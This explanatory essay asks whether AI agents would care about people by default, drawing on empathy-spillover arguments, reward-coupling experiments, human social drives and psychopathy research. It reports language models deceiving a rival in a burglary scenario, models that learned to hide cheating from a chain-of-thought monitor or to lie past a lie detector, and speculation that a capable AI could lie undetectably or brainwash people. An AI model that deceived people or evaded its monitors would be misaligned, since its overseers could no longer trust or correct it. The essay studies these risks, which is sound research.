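Before this spillover is counted, the direct route, which knocks someone over, scores 8 for the robot, and the detour scores 5. At the start, the spillover lowers the direct route's score to 3, so the robot takes the detour. After three rounds the direct route scores 4.8, and the robot still takes the detour. After four rounds it scores 5.1, so the robot takes the direct route and knocks the person over, even though it predicts the fall as accurately as before.

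The learning rate affects how long this takes, but with enough experience of both kinds of fall, $c$ still approaches 0 and $s$ approaches −10. Byrnes thinks that without a special mechanism, spillover in people would not last five minutes.

He also argues that people transfer a feeling from one situation to another only when the reason for it transfers. Someone who enjoys the feel of a fork sliding into tofu can expect to enjoy it with feta, but someone who likes only the taste of tofu can't. By the same reasoning, a person who dislikes being punched because it hurts doesn't have that reason to mind when Ahmed gets punched, since they don't feel the pain.

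### What could make the concern last

Millidge can be right about lasting concern only if something stops or outweighs the correction. The reward model might be unable to distinguish the agent's own falls from other people's. Without $s$, and with equal numbers of both, the robot's best estimate for any fall would stay near −5. But the robot would then take too little care of itself, and its world model would have the information to distinguish the cases.

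The correction might also be very weak. Byrnes still cringes when he sees someone punched in the stomach. He explains that if a flash in the corner of the eye has a 2% chance of preceding a blow, it is worth tensing every time, so the brain has little reason to learn from false alarms. This explanation works for a flinch because flinching does almost no harm. But people have submitted to torture out of concern for others, and learning should correct an error that harmful to the person making it.

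Designers could also stop the correction by freezing the reward model after the robot has learned about its own falls but before it has seen many falls by others. This would keep the model's other mistakes as well.

Finally, the agent might have a mechanism that turns the spillover into actual reward. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes gives the example of an animal with an inborn penalty for seeing a big spider. If the animal shuts its eyes, the penalty stops, and it learns that a hidden spider is fine. But if another learned predictor detects that a spider is probably still there and triggers the penalty, the animal keeps avoiding hidden spiders, because the penalty is real and there is no error to correct. Byrnes thinks human sympathy depends on a similar mechanism, which in effect adds a social term to the reward.

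The two men disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest. In the comments on his essay, Millidge agreed that people often lose empathy with experience. He suggested that where empathy lasts, the brain may be adding real rewards, which could be positive or negative depending on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy. He also agreed that strong optimization would probably remove the empathy that arises by default, but said designers could use it as a hook to build stronger concern.

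Even if understanding people influences what an agent wants, it might not make the agent care about them. A commenter pointed out that an agent that picks up other people's liking for chocolate may conclude that it should eat the chocolate itself, which would cause conflict if there were only one bar.

### Agents that know and agents that care

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, built agents that could observe a partner's hunger without being affected by it, or be affected without observing it. Their simplest test was inspired by experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food and at each step either eats some or passes some to a Partner, which cannot act. Each agent's energy is either high or low. An agent with high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low at each step in which it gets no food,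 and an agent with low energy stays low until it gets food. The episode ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row.

The Possessor's reward is the reduction in its drive, $D$, which measures how far its body is from its preferred state. Yoshida and Man ran four versions 20 times each. In one, the Possessor knew only its own energy. In another, it could also observe the Partner's. In a third, it could not see the Partner's energy, but the Partner's drive counted toward its own:

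$$D=D_{\text{possessor}}+0.5\,D_{\text{partner}}$$

The last version had both observation and coupling.

Without coupling, the Possessor did not learn to keep the Partner fed, even when it could see that the Partner was hungry. With coupling, it kept them both fed for long periods. The difference follows from the drive formula, in which having low energy instead of high adds about 2.94 to an agent's drive. A well-fed Possessor that passes food takes a 10% risk of that increase, which raises its drive by 0.29 on average. An uncoupled Possessor gains nothing in return, while a coupled one gains half of 2.94, or 1.47, by feeding a hungry Partner.

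Knowledge of the Partner's energy became useful once the Possessor had a reason to help. Coupled Possessors that could not observe the Partner's energy gave food indiscriminately, while those that could gave it more often when the Partner needed it.

In a harder version, the Possessor had to carry food along a row of five squares and could see only the Partner's outward "expression", a list of five numbers that a fixed network produced from its energy. The Possessor learned to read expressions by practicing on its own, then applied the same decoder to the Partner. Agents that could read the Partner but had no coupling survived together for about 350 steps. With coupling as well, they survived for 2,600 to 2,800. (Coupled agents with an untrained decoder still managed between 1,100 and 1,600, with large variation, which Yoshida and Man had not expected.)

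This comes closer to testing Millidge's idea, because the agent interpreted its partner using what it had learned about itself. Sharing the decoder did not make the agent care about its partner. However, the network received the partner's decoded energy through a separate input, so it could easily tell the partner's energy from its own. A fairer test would use one large world model that had learned its own concepts of hunger and pain.

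The simplest result also follows almost directly from the setup, since Yoshida and Man show that eating is always best for an uncoupled Possessor. Their networks had layers of only 16 to 64 units, and none of the agents planned with a world model. Their earlier paper, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), describes the coupling as a term in the reward function. The experiments therefore support Byrnes's distinction between knowing and caring, but the designers added the caring themselves. They could do so because the simulator gave them each agent's true energy, or because both agents produced expressions in exactly the same way, unlike a robot and a person.

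### Rewards that depend on how others fare

Researchers had already tried social rewards in groups of learning agents. In 2018, Edward Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind gave agents an aversion to inequality, using a formula from economics:

$$U_i=r_i-\frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\max(r_j-r_i,0)-\frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\max(r_i-r_j,0)$$

Here $r_i$ is agent $i$'s reward, averaged over recent steps, and $N$ is the number of agents. The weight $\alpha$ penalizes an agent for having less reward than others, which resembles envy, and $\beta$ penalizes it for having more, which resembles guilt.

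The agents played two games in which selfish behavior leaves all of them worse off. In one, apples grow only if some agent leaves the orchard to clean a river. Guilt helped in this game because an agent that kept eating while others cleaned was penalized for its advantage. In the other, apples stop growing back if the agents pick too many. Envy helped here because envious agents punished those that overpicked.

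With two agents, giving away one unit lowers the giver's reward by 1 and narrows the gap by 2, so guilt makes the gift worthwhile only if $\beta$ is above 0.5. An envious agent gains $\alpha$ for every unit that a richer neighbor loses, even if nobody else benefits, and envy doesn't make it want anyone else to do well. Better cooperation in the group is therefore poor evidence that its members care about each other.

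Other proposals aim more directly at concern. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) is loosely inspired by the golden rule. Its agent has no access to others' rewards, but it is designed to treat some of its own, such as the penalty for physical harm, as applying to them too. This builds in the spillover that Millidge expects to arise by itself. The assumption is reasonable for injuries but much less so for tastes and ambitions.

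*We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines* (Hewson, 2024) proposes a built-in motive to maximize the reward of others. This motive would give an agent a reason to learn what people want. But the designers would still have to define a person's reward, and the agent could exploit a mistake in that definition, as with any other reward.

### Making self and other overlap

Another approach changes how a network represents people without changing its reward. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) trained language models to process statements about themselves and about others more similarly. They took the idea from research on empathy in the brain. Byrnes says Carauleanu has made claims similar to Millidge's.

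In their test scenario, the model is in a house with a burglar called Bob. Both want to steal an expensive object, but only the model knows which room contains it. Bob asks the model where the object is. The researchers count the answer as deceptive if the model recommends the room with a cheap object.

The researchers wrote pairs of training prompts. In one, the model planned to steal an object and had to suggest a room to itself, and the other described Bob in the same situation. Training reduced the difference between the network's activity on the two prompts at one layer. The researchers trained each model five times and tested each trained model on 250 examples. The table gives the percentage of deceptive answers.

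| Model (parameters) | Before | When asked to be honest | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (7 billion) | 73.6 | 73.2 | 17.3 |
| Gemma (27 billion) | 100 | 100 | 9.4 |
| CalmeRys (78 billion) | 100 | 100 | 2.7 |

General ability hardly changed in the smallest model and fell slightly in the other two, from 8.8 to 8.4 and from 9.0 to 8.5 on a standard test. The effect carried over to a treasure hunt story in the two larger models, which stopped deceiving Bob, but Mistral still deceived him 99.7% of the time. An abstract of the work on the website of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, gives a different result for Mistral on the main task, a fall from 95.2% to 15.9%, so the starting rate probably depends on details of the test.

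These are large reductions in deception, but they don't show that the models cared about Bob. A model whose goal is to get the expensive object would choose the room containing it. Training the model to answer Bob's question the same way pushes it toward the honest answer, whether or not it cares about him. The models could still distinguish themselves from Bob, since they correctly said where he believed an object was in 95% to 100% of cases. A better test of concern would be a situation in which Bob needed something different from the model's own goal.

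Carauleanu and colleagues also tried the method on a small reinforcement learning agent. A blue agent knew which of two landmarks was the goal, and a red agent that didn't know followed it. The blue agent's reward encouraged it to lead the red one into a trap. The researchers then trained the blue agent for 10,000 episodes to have similar internal activity whether the red agent was nearby or out of sight. A second training term was meant to keep its movements close to the original ones. Afterward it behaved much like an agent whose reward had never encouraged deception. The deceptive reward was still in place, so an added training term can at least sometimes counteract a reward that encourages the opposite behavior.

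But this kind of overlap makes the blue agent respond less to the red agent's presence. An agent that ignores others can't easily deceive them, but it also can't look after them. A delivery robot that processed a street the same way with or without pedestrians would drive into anyone in its path.

### Whether repeated dealings can produce lasting concern

An agent without a social reward may still deal with the same people for years and do better when they do well. A commenter on *Against empathy-by-default* suggested that this could be enough to produce caring in a very social species whose young cannot survive alone, because the well-being of others would often predict an animal's own.

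The robot's reward model can represent this. If every pedestrian's fall delayed the robot and reduced its reward by 4, $c$ would settle at −4 instead of 0, and learning would preserve the robot's aversion because it would be a correct prediction. As long as falls kept reducing its reward, the robot would avoid hurting people without having to work out each time that hurting them would lead to a loss.

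Matthew Barnett, who joined the discussion, thinks such lessons become moral principles. In a prosperous society at peace, most people usually gain more by helping others than by hurting them. He argues that as they learn this, they come to believe that hurting people is wrong, not just against their own interests, so they don't start hurting each other as soon as circumstances change. He thinks different conditions would eventually produce different morals. For example, if killing animals for food became illegal and taboo, most people would probably come to think it wrong.

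Byrnes objects that people drop most habits once the habits stop being useful. As a child he did not drive a car, because it was illegal and dangerous, but he started without hesitation when he was old enough. Wearing comfortable shoes and using a bookmark are usually good ideas too, yet nobody regards them as moral duties. He concludes that people have an inborn drive to adopt the norms of those they admire, and that a selfish agent without this drive would not turn useful habits into principles.

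Barnett replied that people internalize only some useful behavior, mainly what others teach them to see in moral terms. He suspects that moral conviction makes a person easier to trust, since someone who thinks theft is wrong is a safer guest than someone who finds it unprofitable. This could explain why evolution or culture would favor sincere principles, but not how an agent that learns only from its own reward would acquire them.

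Suppose that helping a customer costs the robot 1 and brings a return favor worth 4, so the critic values helping at 3. Then the favors stop. With a learning rate of 0.1, after $k$ more acts of help the estimate is

$$-1+4\times0.9^{k}$$

which first drops below zero at $k=14$. The robot therefore helps 14 times for nothing before it stops. A planner with a good world model might not help even once, because it could foresee that a customer who was moving away would never return the favor. Better understanding would then make the concern end sooner.

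One of Yoshida and Man's experiments comes close to testing repeated interaction. Two agents share a field, and accidents sometimes leave one of them unable to move until the other feeds it. A selfish agent might rescue its partner so that the partner could rescue it later, but uncoupled agents didn't learn to do this. But the incentive was weak. Each agent had only a 0.0005 chance of an accident at each step, so with a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted chance that it would later have an accident and need rescuing was about 5%. Agents that needed each other more often might learn to help.

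They might go on helping even after the dependence ended. The maze agent that kept collecting surplus keys shows that a habit can outlast its usefulness when training has stopped. An agent that keeps learning could lose the habit, so designers would have to protect it, for example by freezing the part of the critic that sustains it while the partners still needed each other.

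## What human social motivation shows about AI

Yoshida and Man's agents cared about their partners only because the designers had added a reward term for it. Humans learn far more than those agents did, and most still care when a stranger gets hurt. Humans are the main evidence that a capable learning agent can care about others.

Building on this evidence, Byrnes argues in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026) that if people can do things that ultimately lead to a good future, sufficiently human-like AIs presumably can too. He adds that we are in trouble whatever we build if people can't. But designers can use the human example only if they know what mechanism produces concern for others and could write it into code.

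### A learner steered by inborn drives

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes divides the brain into two systems. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, starts out knowing almost nothing and learns during a person's lifetime. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains genetically specified circuits that produce inborn drives, which make pain bad and eating when hungry good. On this account, the Steering Subsystem supplies the brain's reward function, while the Learning Subsystem holds its world model and critic.

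Experiments on mice support part of this account. In 2011, Dayu Lin and colleagues used light to switch on a small group of neurons in the hypothalamus of male mice, and the mice attacked females and even an inflated glove. Males without young of their own often attack pups, but when Catherine Dulac's laboratory switched on a different group of neurons in such males in 2014, they groomed the pups instead. So the hypothalamus contains cells that can trigger hostile or caring behavior. These experiments don't show how such cells respond to what an animal has learned.

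Neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain does reinforcement learning. The best-known evidence that it does comes from Wolfram Schultz's recordings of dopamine neurons in monkeys. The neurons fired when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once a monkey had learned that a signal predicted juice, they fired at the signal instead, and they went quiet if the juice did not follow. This pattern closely matches $\delta$, the error that trains a critic in temporal-difference learning. But in 2022, Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues reported dopamine signals in mice that better fitted a different rule, in which the animal looks back from a reward to work out what caused it.

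Karl Friston's theory of active inference has no separate reward and holds that the brain acts to make its own predictions come true. Byrnes dismisses this as nonsense because people can want something without expecting it, and vice versa. This dismissal is hasty, since Friston's followers treat preferences as a special kind of expectation. A reader of *Reward Function Design* suggested a milder alternative, that the brain combines reinforcement learning with feedback control like a thermostat's, and Byrnes agreed.

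Researchers also disagree about how much the Learning Subsystem has to learn. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues that babies are born with some knowledge of objects and other agents, and many evolutionary psychologists think that evolution built in social concepts too. If they are right, designers would have to copy much more than a reward function. And if the brain doesn't do reinforcement learning, people would still show that a learning system can care about others, but not that a reward function can produce that care.

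### How a thought can trigger a reward

The cortex builds its concepts from scratch, so they don't come with labels that the hypothalamus could use. Byrnes compares them to millions of entries such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823". One combination of entries represents the thought that Jun just told you Xiu thinks you're cute. That thought feels good, so a genetically specified circuit must somehow respond to it. Explaining how it does so is a case of the symbol grounding problem.

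Byrnes proposes a solution that has several steps:

1. Inborn detectors in the brainstem respond to rough signs of a person, such as a face, a way of walking or a voice. They switch on a signal that means "thinking of a conspecific", a member of the same species.
2. A learned predictor finds out which thoughts tend to accompany that signal. It can then switch the signal on when nobody is in the room.
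3. While the signal is on, the brain stops attending to its own bodily feelings for a fraction of a second. Any concept of a feeling that is active at that moment therefore comes from thinking about the other person.
4. Another predictor, which has learned what these concepts mean from the person's own feelings, reads them and tells the Steering Subsystem that the other person seems pleased or hurt.

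The Steering Subsystem then produces a reward. Byrnes gives no formula, but a simple version would be

$$R=f\times a\times p$$

where $p$ is how pleased or hurt the other person seems, $a$ is how important the encounter feels, and $f$ is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. If a friend seems to be in pain at $p=-10$, with $f=1$ and $a=0.8$, the reward is −8. For an enemy at $f=-1$ it would be +8, which is schadenfreude.

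The hidden spider example in *Social drives 1* shows why it matters that a prediction can trigger the reward. Suppose that seeing the spider brings a reward of −10. When the animal closes its eyes, its critic's initial estimate is similar, say −8. If no penalty arrived, that estimate would shrink to about −0.9 after ten tries at a learning rate of 0.2.

But if the animal's learned prediction that the spider is still there triggers a reward of −8, the estimate stays at −8 when the animal closes its eyes, and its fear continues.

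The predictor also must not learn while the animal's eyes are closed, or it would soon predict that closing them makes spiders go away. Byrnes proposes that its learning rate is zero except when the animal is looking. He thinks the predictor that recognizes people works the same way, learning only when other people are present but still operating when they are absent.

He illustrates the result with a thought experiment in which a supernatural being called Omega offers him a button. Pressing it would get his spouse a small bubble tea but vaporize a planet of happy aliens, so far away that no signal from them could ever reach him, and nobody would ever know. He refuses because the thought of what happened to the aliens would itself be unpleasant, as real and immediate as stubbing his toe. An AI with a behaviorist reward, which does not depend on its thoughts, would receive no such penalty.

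### Sympathy and approval

Byrnes uses "sympathy reward" to mean the reward people get when a friend seems pleased, or the penalty when a friend is in pain. He thinks the same circuit produces "approval reward", which makes people want their friends and those they admire to think well of them. The inborn detectors respond strongly to eye contact and to someone walking up and saying "hey". At such moments the other person is nearly always thinking about you, so if she seems pleased, she is probably pleased with you.

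People can also get approval reward by imagining how they look to others. Byrnes guesses that a typical person may do this 10,000 times a day and get a small reward each time, and he thinks this is what we sometimes call pride. Someone whose friends like baggy jeans feels slightly proud of wearing them even when no friend is around. People can come to take pride in being honest in the same way.

Sympathy reward would not be enough for an AI, because on its own it gives an agent a reason to make people feel good by any available means, such as strapping them to tables on heroin drips. Byrnes thinks people don't want to do this because approval reward leads them to take pride in following norms and respecting what others want.

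### How much of this is tested

Byrnes says he is less confident in the later parts of his account. He regards the brain's division into learning and steering as rock-solid, is fairly confident in his explanation of how the brain reads other people's feelings, and calls the circuit for compassion and spite speculative and "oversimplified at best". Even the part he is surest of includes claims that neuroscientists dispute.

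Animal studies are consistent with the circuit but don't rule out other explanations. Márquez and colleagues found in 2015 that rats would choose the arm of a maze that helped another rat. Bartal and colleagues found in 2014 that rats freed a trapped rat only if they felt friendly toward it. Byrnes admits there could be a simpler explanation, such as rats having an inborn liking for the squeaks of a happy rat.

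The theory is also flexible enough to be hard to refute. Byrnes's impression is that sympathy and the desire for approval vary somewhat independently between people, which is not what we might expect if one circuit produces both. His explanation is that what people learn depends on what sets the circuit off. Someone who reacts only to direct eye contact will mostly learn to seek approval, while someone who also reacts to a voice in the distance will learn more compassion. This explanation is possible, but researchers would have to measure those reactions in advance to test it.

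One reader objected that people can feel real compassion for an injured enemy soldier while still opposing his side, although the circuit should make them enjoy his pain. Another, responding to *Social drives 2*, argued that approval can keep a norm going but cannot explain how people began to punish harmless oddities such as unfashionable clothes. Byrnes replied that social patterns may arise for other reasons before people come to approve of them. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* gives approval a larger part, arguing that it was a reward that started the spread of norms early in human history.

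In June 2026, Byrnes added a notice to *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, his earlier account of why people like and admire each other, warning that very little of it still seemed worth reading. He could come to think the same of his present account. The broader claim that people have some inborn social drives is much safer. Scientific American's *The Good and Bad of Empathy* describes the sharing of feelings as a biological response found in many species, which evolved with parental care and group living.

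### From people to AI

Humans show that concern for others is compatible with great ability. They also suggest that a designer doesn't have to define kindness in code, since genes can't contain a definition of it either, and some combination of drives and upbringing was enough to produce it. But an AI would develop without a human body, at a different speed and perhaps alongside many copies of itself, so the same drives might have different effects.

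They don't work reliably in people, either. *Social drives 1* lists five ways in which sympathy can fail. A person may not think about the sufferer, may not see him as a person, may see him as an enemy or as unimportant, or may believe that he is doing fine. Sympathy encourages these failures because it makes another person's pain unpleasant, so looking away brings relief. Byrnes finds it harder to explain why anyone pays attention to a suffering friend. He thinks part of the answer is that people like to see themselves as compassionate.

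Seeing pedestrians as less important is enough to make the parcel robot harm them, even if it doesn't hate them. Suppose its reward includes the sympathy formula, with $f=1$, and that a fall means $p=-10$ for the pedestrian. At $a=1$ the direct route scores 8 − 10 = −2, so the robot takes the detour, which scores 5. If pedestrians come to seem less important and $a$ drops to 0.2, the direct route scores 8 − 2 = 6, and the robot knocks them over again.

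Whom people care about also depends on their culture and on what they have recently read. Byrnes describes someone who thinks of bees as little machines until he reads a blog post or his friends start to care about them. An AI could err in either direction, by treating people the way most people treat bacteria or by spending resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

#### Whether kindness needs a balance of power

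Byrnes was long unsure whether approval reward works only between people who can catch and shame each other. When he feels tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures getting caught. A far more capable AI could devise lies for which getting caught was practically inconceivable, so it would never picture being caught. If it simply wanted admiration, it might brainwash people into adoring it.

On the other hand, people sometimes care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and they don't try to brainwash the character. Byrnes also noticed that he hardly minds annoying people when he is sure he is right. He concluded that his honesty comes mainly from pride in being honest and correct, and less from fear of exposure. He thinks such pride can survive extreme differences in power, but only if it develops in the right way.

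This is introspection by one unusually scrupulous man. He also mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who he thinks stayed fairly sane and humble while holding great power in Singapore for 30 years, but one ruler is weak evidence, and people who gain power are not a random sample. Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials who could turn on him, so there is no human precedent for an AI that could run everything itself.

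There is no precedent for the agent's ability either. Byrnes sees no obvious link between intelligence and goodness in people. The mathematician Emmy Noether was brilliant and by all accounts kind, while William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, spent his later years promoting racist eugenics. Even if there were a clear link in people, we could infer little from it about an agent far outside the human range.

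### Raising an AI in a loving family

Children learn manners and morals from the people around them, but they are born ready to care what those people feel and think. People have also raised wolves and chimpanzees with great kindness, and some of these animals have still caused terrible injuries. The common suggestion to bring up an AI as parents bring up a child may therefore fail if the AI lacks the disposition that children are born with.

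Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, objected that a child responds to kind but firm parents by becoming kind because evolution built that response. Programmers would have to build the same response into an AI, and he thought it would be easier to program kindness directly. Byrnes objects to relying on childhood because a brain-like AI keeps learning. Parents can shape a child's behavior while he lives at home, but he may drop much of it after some years in a distant city. An AI would likewise settle into whatever behavior its reward favored in the real world.

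Upbringing still matters when the drives are present. In Romania, researchers randomly assigned young children from orphanages to either foster families or continued institutional care, and those in foster families were more likely to form secure attachments to their caregivers. All these children presumably had ordinary human drives, but the orphanages provided too little of the experience those drives require to produce secure attachment. Byrnes also expects early experience to matter more for an AI that soon takes irreversible actions or edits its own code, because it could make its early goals permanent.

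David Jilk and colleagues proposed in 2017 that designers should work out the human social drives and build them into an AI before raising it among people. Byrnes thinks this upbringing would probably work, but doubts that it requires a human family. Language models, by contrast, learn their social behavior from human text.

### Copying the drives

Byrnes's July 2026 notes are his most direct attempt to base an AI design on human social motivation. He would keep sympathy and approval but never let $f$ become negative, which would remove the rewards for enemies' suffering and for picking fights. He argues that an AI could still oppose a bully out of sympathy for the victims. But leaving out a major human emotion might make the AI worse at recognizing it in others, because the proposed circuit detects other people's feelings using predictors trained on one's own.

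The design needs three things:

- Concepts of human emotions that the reward function can find inside the world model. The AI might have human-like emotions itself, or it might watch a lot of video and form the concepts, which programmers would then locate and label. Byrnes leans toward the second method.
- A way to make sure that the AI uses those concepts when it thinks about people. Detectors for faces and voices could do for it what the brainstem does for us.
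- Experience that connects the concepts to rewards. Video might be enough for sympathy, but approval requires live conversations in which people can judge the AI.

Programmers could choose whose approval the AI wanted, whereas parents can't choose whose approval their teenagers want. But programmers would have much less control over how the AI tried to earn that approval. If the AI admires a man called Hugh, every reward it gets will involve his approval, but it will get some of those rewards without being honest, so it may learn only to seem honest.

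Byrnes prefers to start from something the agent already enjoys. Suppose Bob loves wine. He admires people who know about wine, wants them to admire him, and so becomes a proud connoisseur. In the same way, an AI with an innate dislike of confusion might admire clear thinkers and come to take pride in finding the truth and sharing it. Byrnes explains his own scrupulous honesty this way, and admits that familiarity may be part of why the idea appeals to him. He would ask such a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd" of an AI to work out how to protect the world from dangerous AIs and then tell people their options.

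A commenter asked how the AI would decide what to disagree about, and suspected that people decide this largely through an unconscious calculation about status. Byrnes answered that people sometimes defend a principle when they expect everyone to scorn them for it. This shows that people can take pride in something they don't expect to raise their status, but it doesn't show that truth-seekers would be as dedicated without the hope of admiration. A designer who copied only their curiosity might get an AI that didn't share its discoveries.

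The strength of each drive is another open question. With no sympathy, the AI would be indifferent to suffering, and with too much, it would want the heroin drips. Byrnes argues that some setting in between should make sympathy important without letting it override everything else, but he doesn't know what that setting is or when designers should stop updating the AI's desires.

Nobody has yet built an agent from this proposal. Byrnes says he hates the plan and expects it to fail, but he calls it his favorite because the alternatives seem even worse to him.

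### Rewards that read the AI's thoughts

Sympathy for absent people requires a reward that responds to what the agent believes. To build such a reward for an AI, designers would need an interpretability tool, a method for reading a network's internal activity. A common one is the probe, a small classifier that might, for example, estimate from that activity whether a model is lying.

Many safety researchers strongly oppose using such readings in training, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls "the most forbidden technique". Yudkowsky warned in 2022 that penalizing a model for the bad thoughts a detector finds partly trains it to have bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Developers would then lose the tool they need to check the finished model.

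In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (February 2026), Byrnes agrees with them about language models, where training on the penalty can change the same network that the detector reads. He thinks the brain avoids the most obvious form of the problem because it stores beliefs and desires separately. Prediction errors train the world model, while rewards train the critic. A penalty for thinking about a friend's pain can change what a person wants, but it doesn't directly change that person's concept of pain so that the detector misses it.

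A week later Byrnes added a correction. Suppose the world model already contains two deceptive plans, and the detector catches only one of them. If the agent happens to try the other one, it gets rewarded and will use that plan more often. For the parcel robot, a detector might penalize any plan that activates the concept "person falls". The robot can't erase the concept, but it may happen to think of the same route as "push through the obstruction", which doesn't activate "person falls". People who avoid seeing a victim as a person do something similar.

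A reader of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* argued that a learner would not give up the concepts that trigger its sympathy, because they are useful for much else. When someone raised a similar point about the February essay, Byrnes replied that the agent can keep an accurate model of other people's feelings in a form that the detector doesn't pick up. It would still understand people, but that understanding would no longer affect what it wanted.

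#### What training against a detector does

Language models provide the clearest evidence that training a model against a monitor can make the monitor unreliable. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers used one model to read the notes that another wrote while coding, and they penalized the coding model when its notes revealed an intention to cheat. After enough of this training, the coding model still cheated often, but its notes no longer revealed the intention.

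Readings of a model's internal activity might be more or less reliable than those written notes. In 2025, Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave used a lie detector that reads this activity to help decide which of a model's answers to reward. Under some settings, the model learned to lie in ways the detector missed. It learned to be honest when the detector was accurate enough or when training kept the model close to its original behavior.

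*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, by a Google DeepMind researcher, argues for more such experiments. The author doesn't know whether a fresh probe would still work on a model that had trained against an old one, or how much harder a probe is to defeat when it affects only the reward and gives the model no direct signal about how to change its activity. He is more worried about replacing the probe every hundred steps or so, since the model might end up with thoughts that no simple probe can read. He also expects training to favor whatever is easiest for the model to learn, so a detector may be good enough if honesty is easier than evasion.

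One commenter objected that companies would get the burden of proof backwards. They would use any technique that appeared to stop cheating unless somebody had already shown that it hid the cheating, and they might have no independent detector left to check whether it did.

None of this directly tests Byrnes's version, which depends on the reward not training the world model. To test it, researchers could build a small model-based agent, train its world model only on prediction, and attach a penalty to one concept in that model. They could then count how often the planner finds harmful plans that don't activate the concept, and check whether better planners find more of them.

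## What psychopathy shows about AI

Writers on AI often cite psychopaths as proof that someone can be intelligent without caring about others. Some psychopaths can work out what a stranger wants, charm him and take his savings, and feel nothing about it afterward. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes uses the example more cautiously, to help readers picture an agent without social drives. He says only that such an agent's view of the world "overlaps somewhat" with a callous sociopath's.

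The comparison supports separability only if psychopaths understand people and pursue their own goals about as well as anyone else, and differ mainly in what they care about. They would then have a normal world model and planner but lack a social reward. Even so, they would show only that this combination can exist. Byrnes's claim that AI will be callous by default depends on which reward functions engineers know how to write, so it could still be true even if psychopathy turned out to be something quite different.

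### What Hare's checklist measures

Psychologists usually measure psychopathy with Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist-Revised. A trained rater interviews the person, reads the available records and scores 20 items at 0, 1 or 2. In *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals*, Chang, Tillem and colleagues (2021) sort the items into four groups: interpersonal traits (such as charm), emotional traits (such as lack of remorse), impulsiveness, and antisocial conduct. In the United States, a score of at least 30 out of 40 counts as psychopathy. About 1% of the general population and 15–25% of prisoners reach it.

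A person can score high on the checklist without being callous. Only four items are about emotional traits, so someone who scored 0 on all four and 2 on the other 16 would have 32 points and count as a psychopath. Real profiles are rarely that lopsided, but two people with the same total can be very different. The checklist also counts criminal history, which makes it less surprising that, as Chang and colleagues report, psychopaths commit two to three times as many crimes as other people.

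The American Psychiatric Association's manual, DSM-5, lists antisocial personality disorder as a diagnosis, but not "sociopath." It defines the disorder mainly by a long history of rule-breaking, irresponsibility and aggression. Between 50% and 66% of male prisoners meet that definition, far more than reach Hare's cutoff, and many who meet it are not especially cold. Byrnes's imagined agent resembles a person who scores high on Hare's emotional items, whatever that person's other scores.

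### Whether psychopaths know right from wrong

The best-known evidence for a clean separation comes from Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don’t care*. They gave 21 moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic and 23 non-psychopathic offenders in a Dutch forensic hospital, and to 35 men with no convictions. Some dilemmas involved impersonal harm, such as flipping a switch so that a runaway trolley kills one person instead of five. Others involved personal harm, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley.

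All three groups accepted impersonal harms more often than personal ones, and the psychopaths' answers did not differ significantly from the other groups'. But a stress test that raised the other groups' levels of the hormone cortisol did not significantly raise the psychopaths'. Cima and colleagues concluded that psychopaths understand moral distinctions but don't care about them.

That is a lot to conclude from 14 men. A comparison between groups of 14 and 35 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is large, about 0.9 standard deviations. The reported checklist scores are also inconsistent. The psychopaths' average was 27.1 with a standard deviation of 8.6, but if they had all scored at least 26, as the study's definition required, the standard deviation could not have been much above 4. Finally, the men answered the question "Would you do it?", which is about choice more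 than judgment. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* treats the two as separate and finds a difference only in choice.

Larger bodies of evidence suggest that psychopaths' moral judgment is slightly unusual. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) point out that several studies of explicit moral judgment found no consistent deficit, but in their own experiment psychopathic offenders were more willing to excuse accidental harm. In 2018, Julia Marshall, Ashley Watts and Scott Lilienfeld combined the available studies and found that psychopathy had a correlation of 0.16 with unusual moral decisions and 0.10 with poorer moral reasoning. The first correlation accounts for under 3% of the variation between people.

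Another test asks people to distinguish moral wrongs, such as hitting a waiter, from breaches of convention, such as wearing pajamas to a restaurant. In 1995, James Blair found that ten psychopaths in British secure hospitals treated the breaches of convention as seriously as the moral wrongs, possibly because they wanted to seem reformed. Eyal Aharoni and colleagues later removed that incentive by telling offenders that half the acts belonged in each category. The offenders' total psychopathy scores then did not predict their mistakes.

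*Psychopaths and blame* points out that intelligence explained 54% of the variation in Aharoni's test, and that offenders with higher scores on the emotional items did do worse. A clever offender can presumably learn how other people use the word "wrong" without sharing the feelings behind it. He might then misjudge cases that nobody has discussed, much as the parcel robot's critic can be wrong about a street the robot has never tried.

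### Responses to other people's pain

Psychopaths would be a poor model of a callous but perceptive agent if they could not represent what others feel. *People with psychopathy can empathize with others* (University of Groningen, 2013) describes how Harma Meffert and colleagues investigated this by scanning the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 control subjects. Participants first watched films of two people touching hands in a loving, dismissive, painful or neutral way. They then watched the films again after being told to empathize with the people in them. Finally, a researcher touched the participants' own hands in similar ways to find out which brain regions responded to the real experience.

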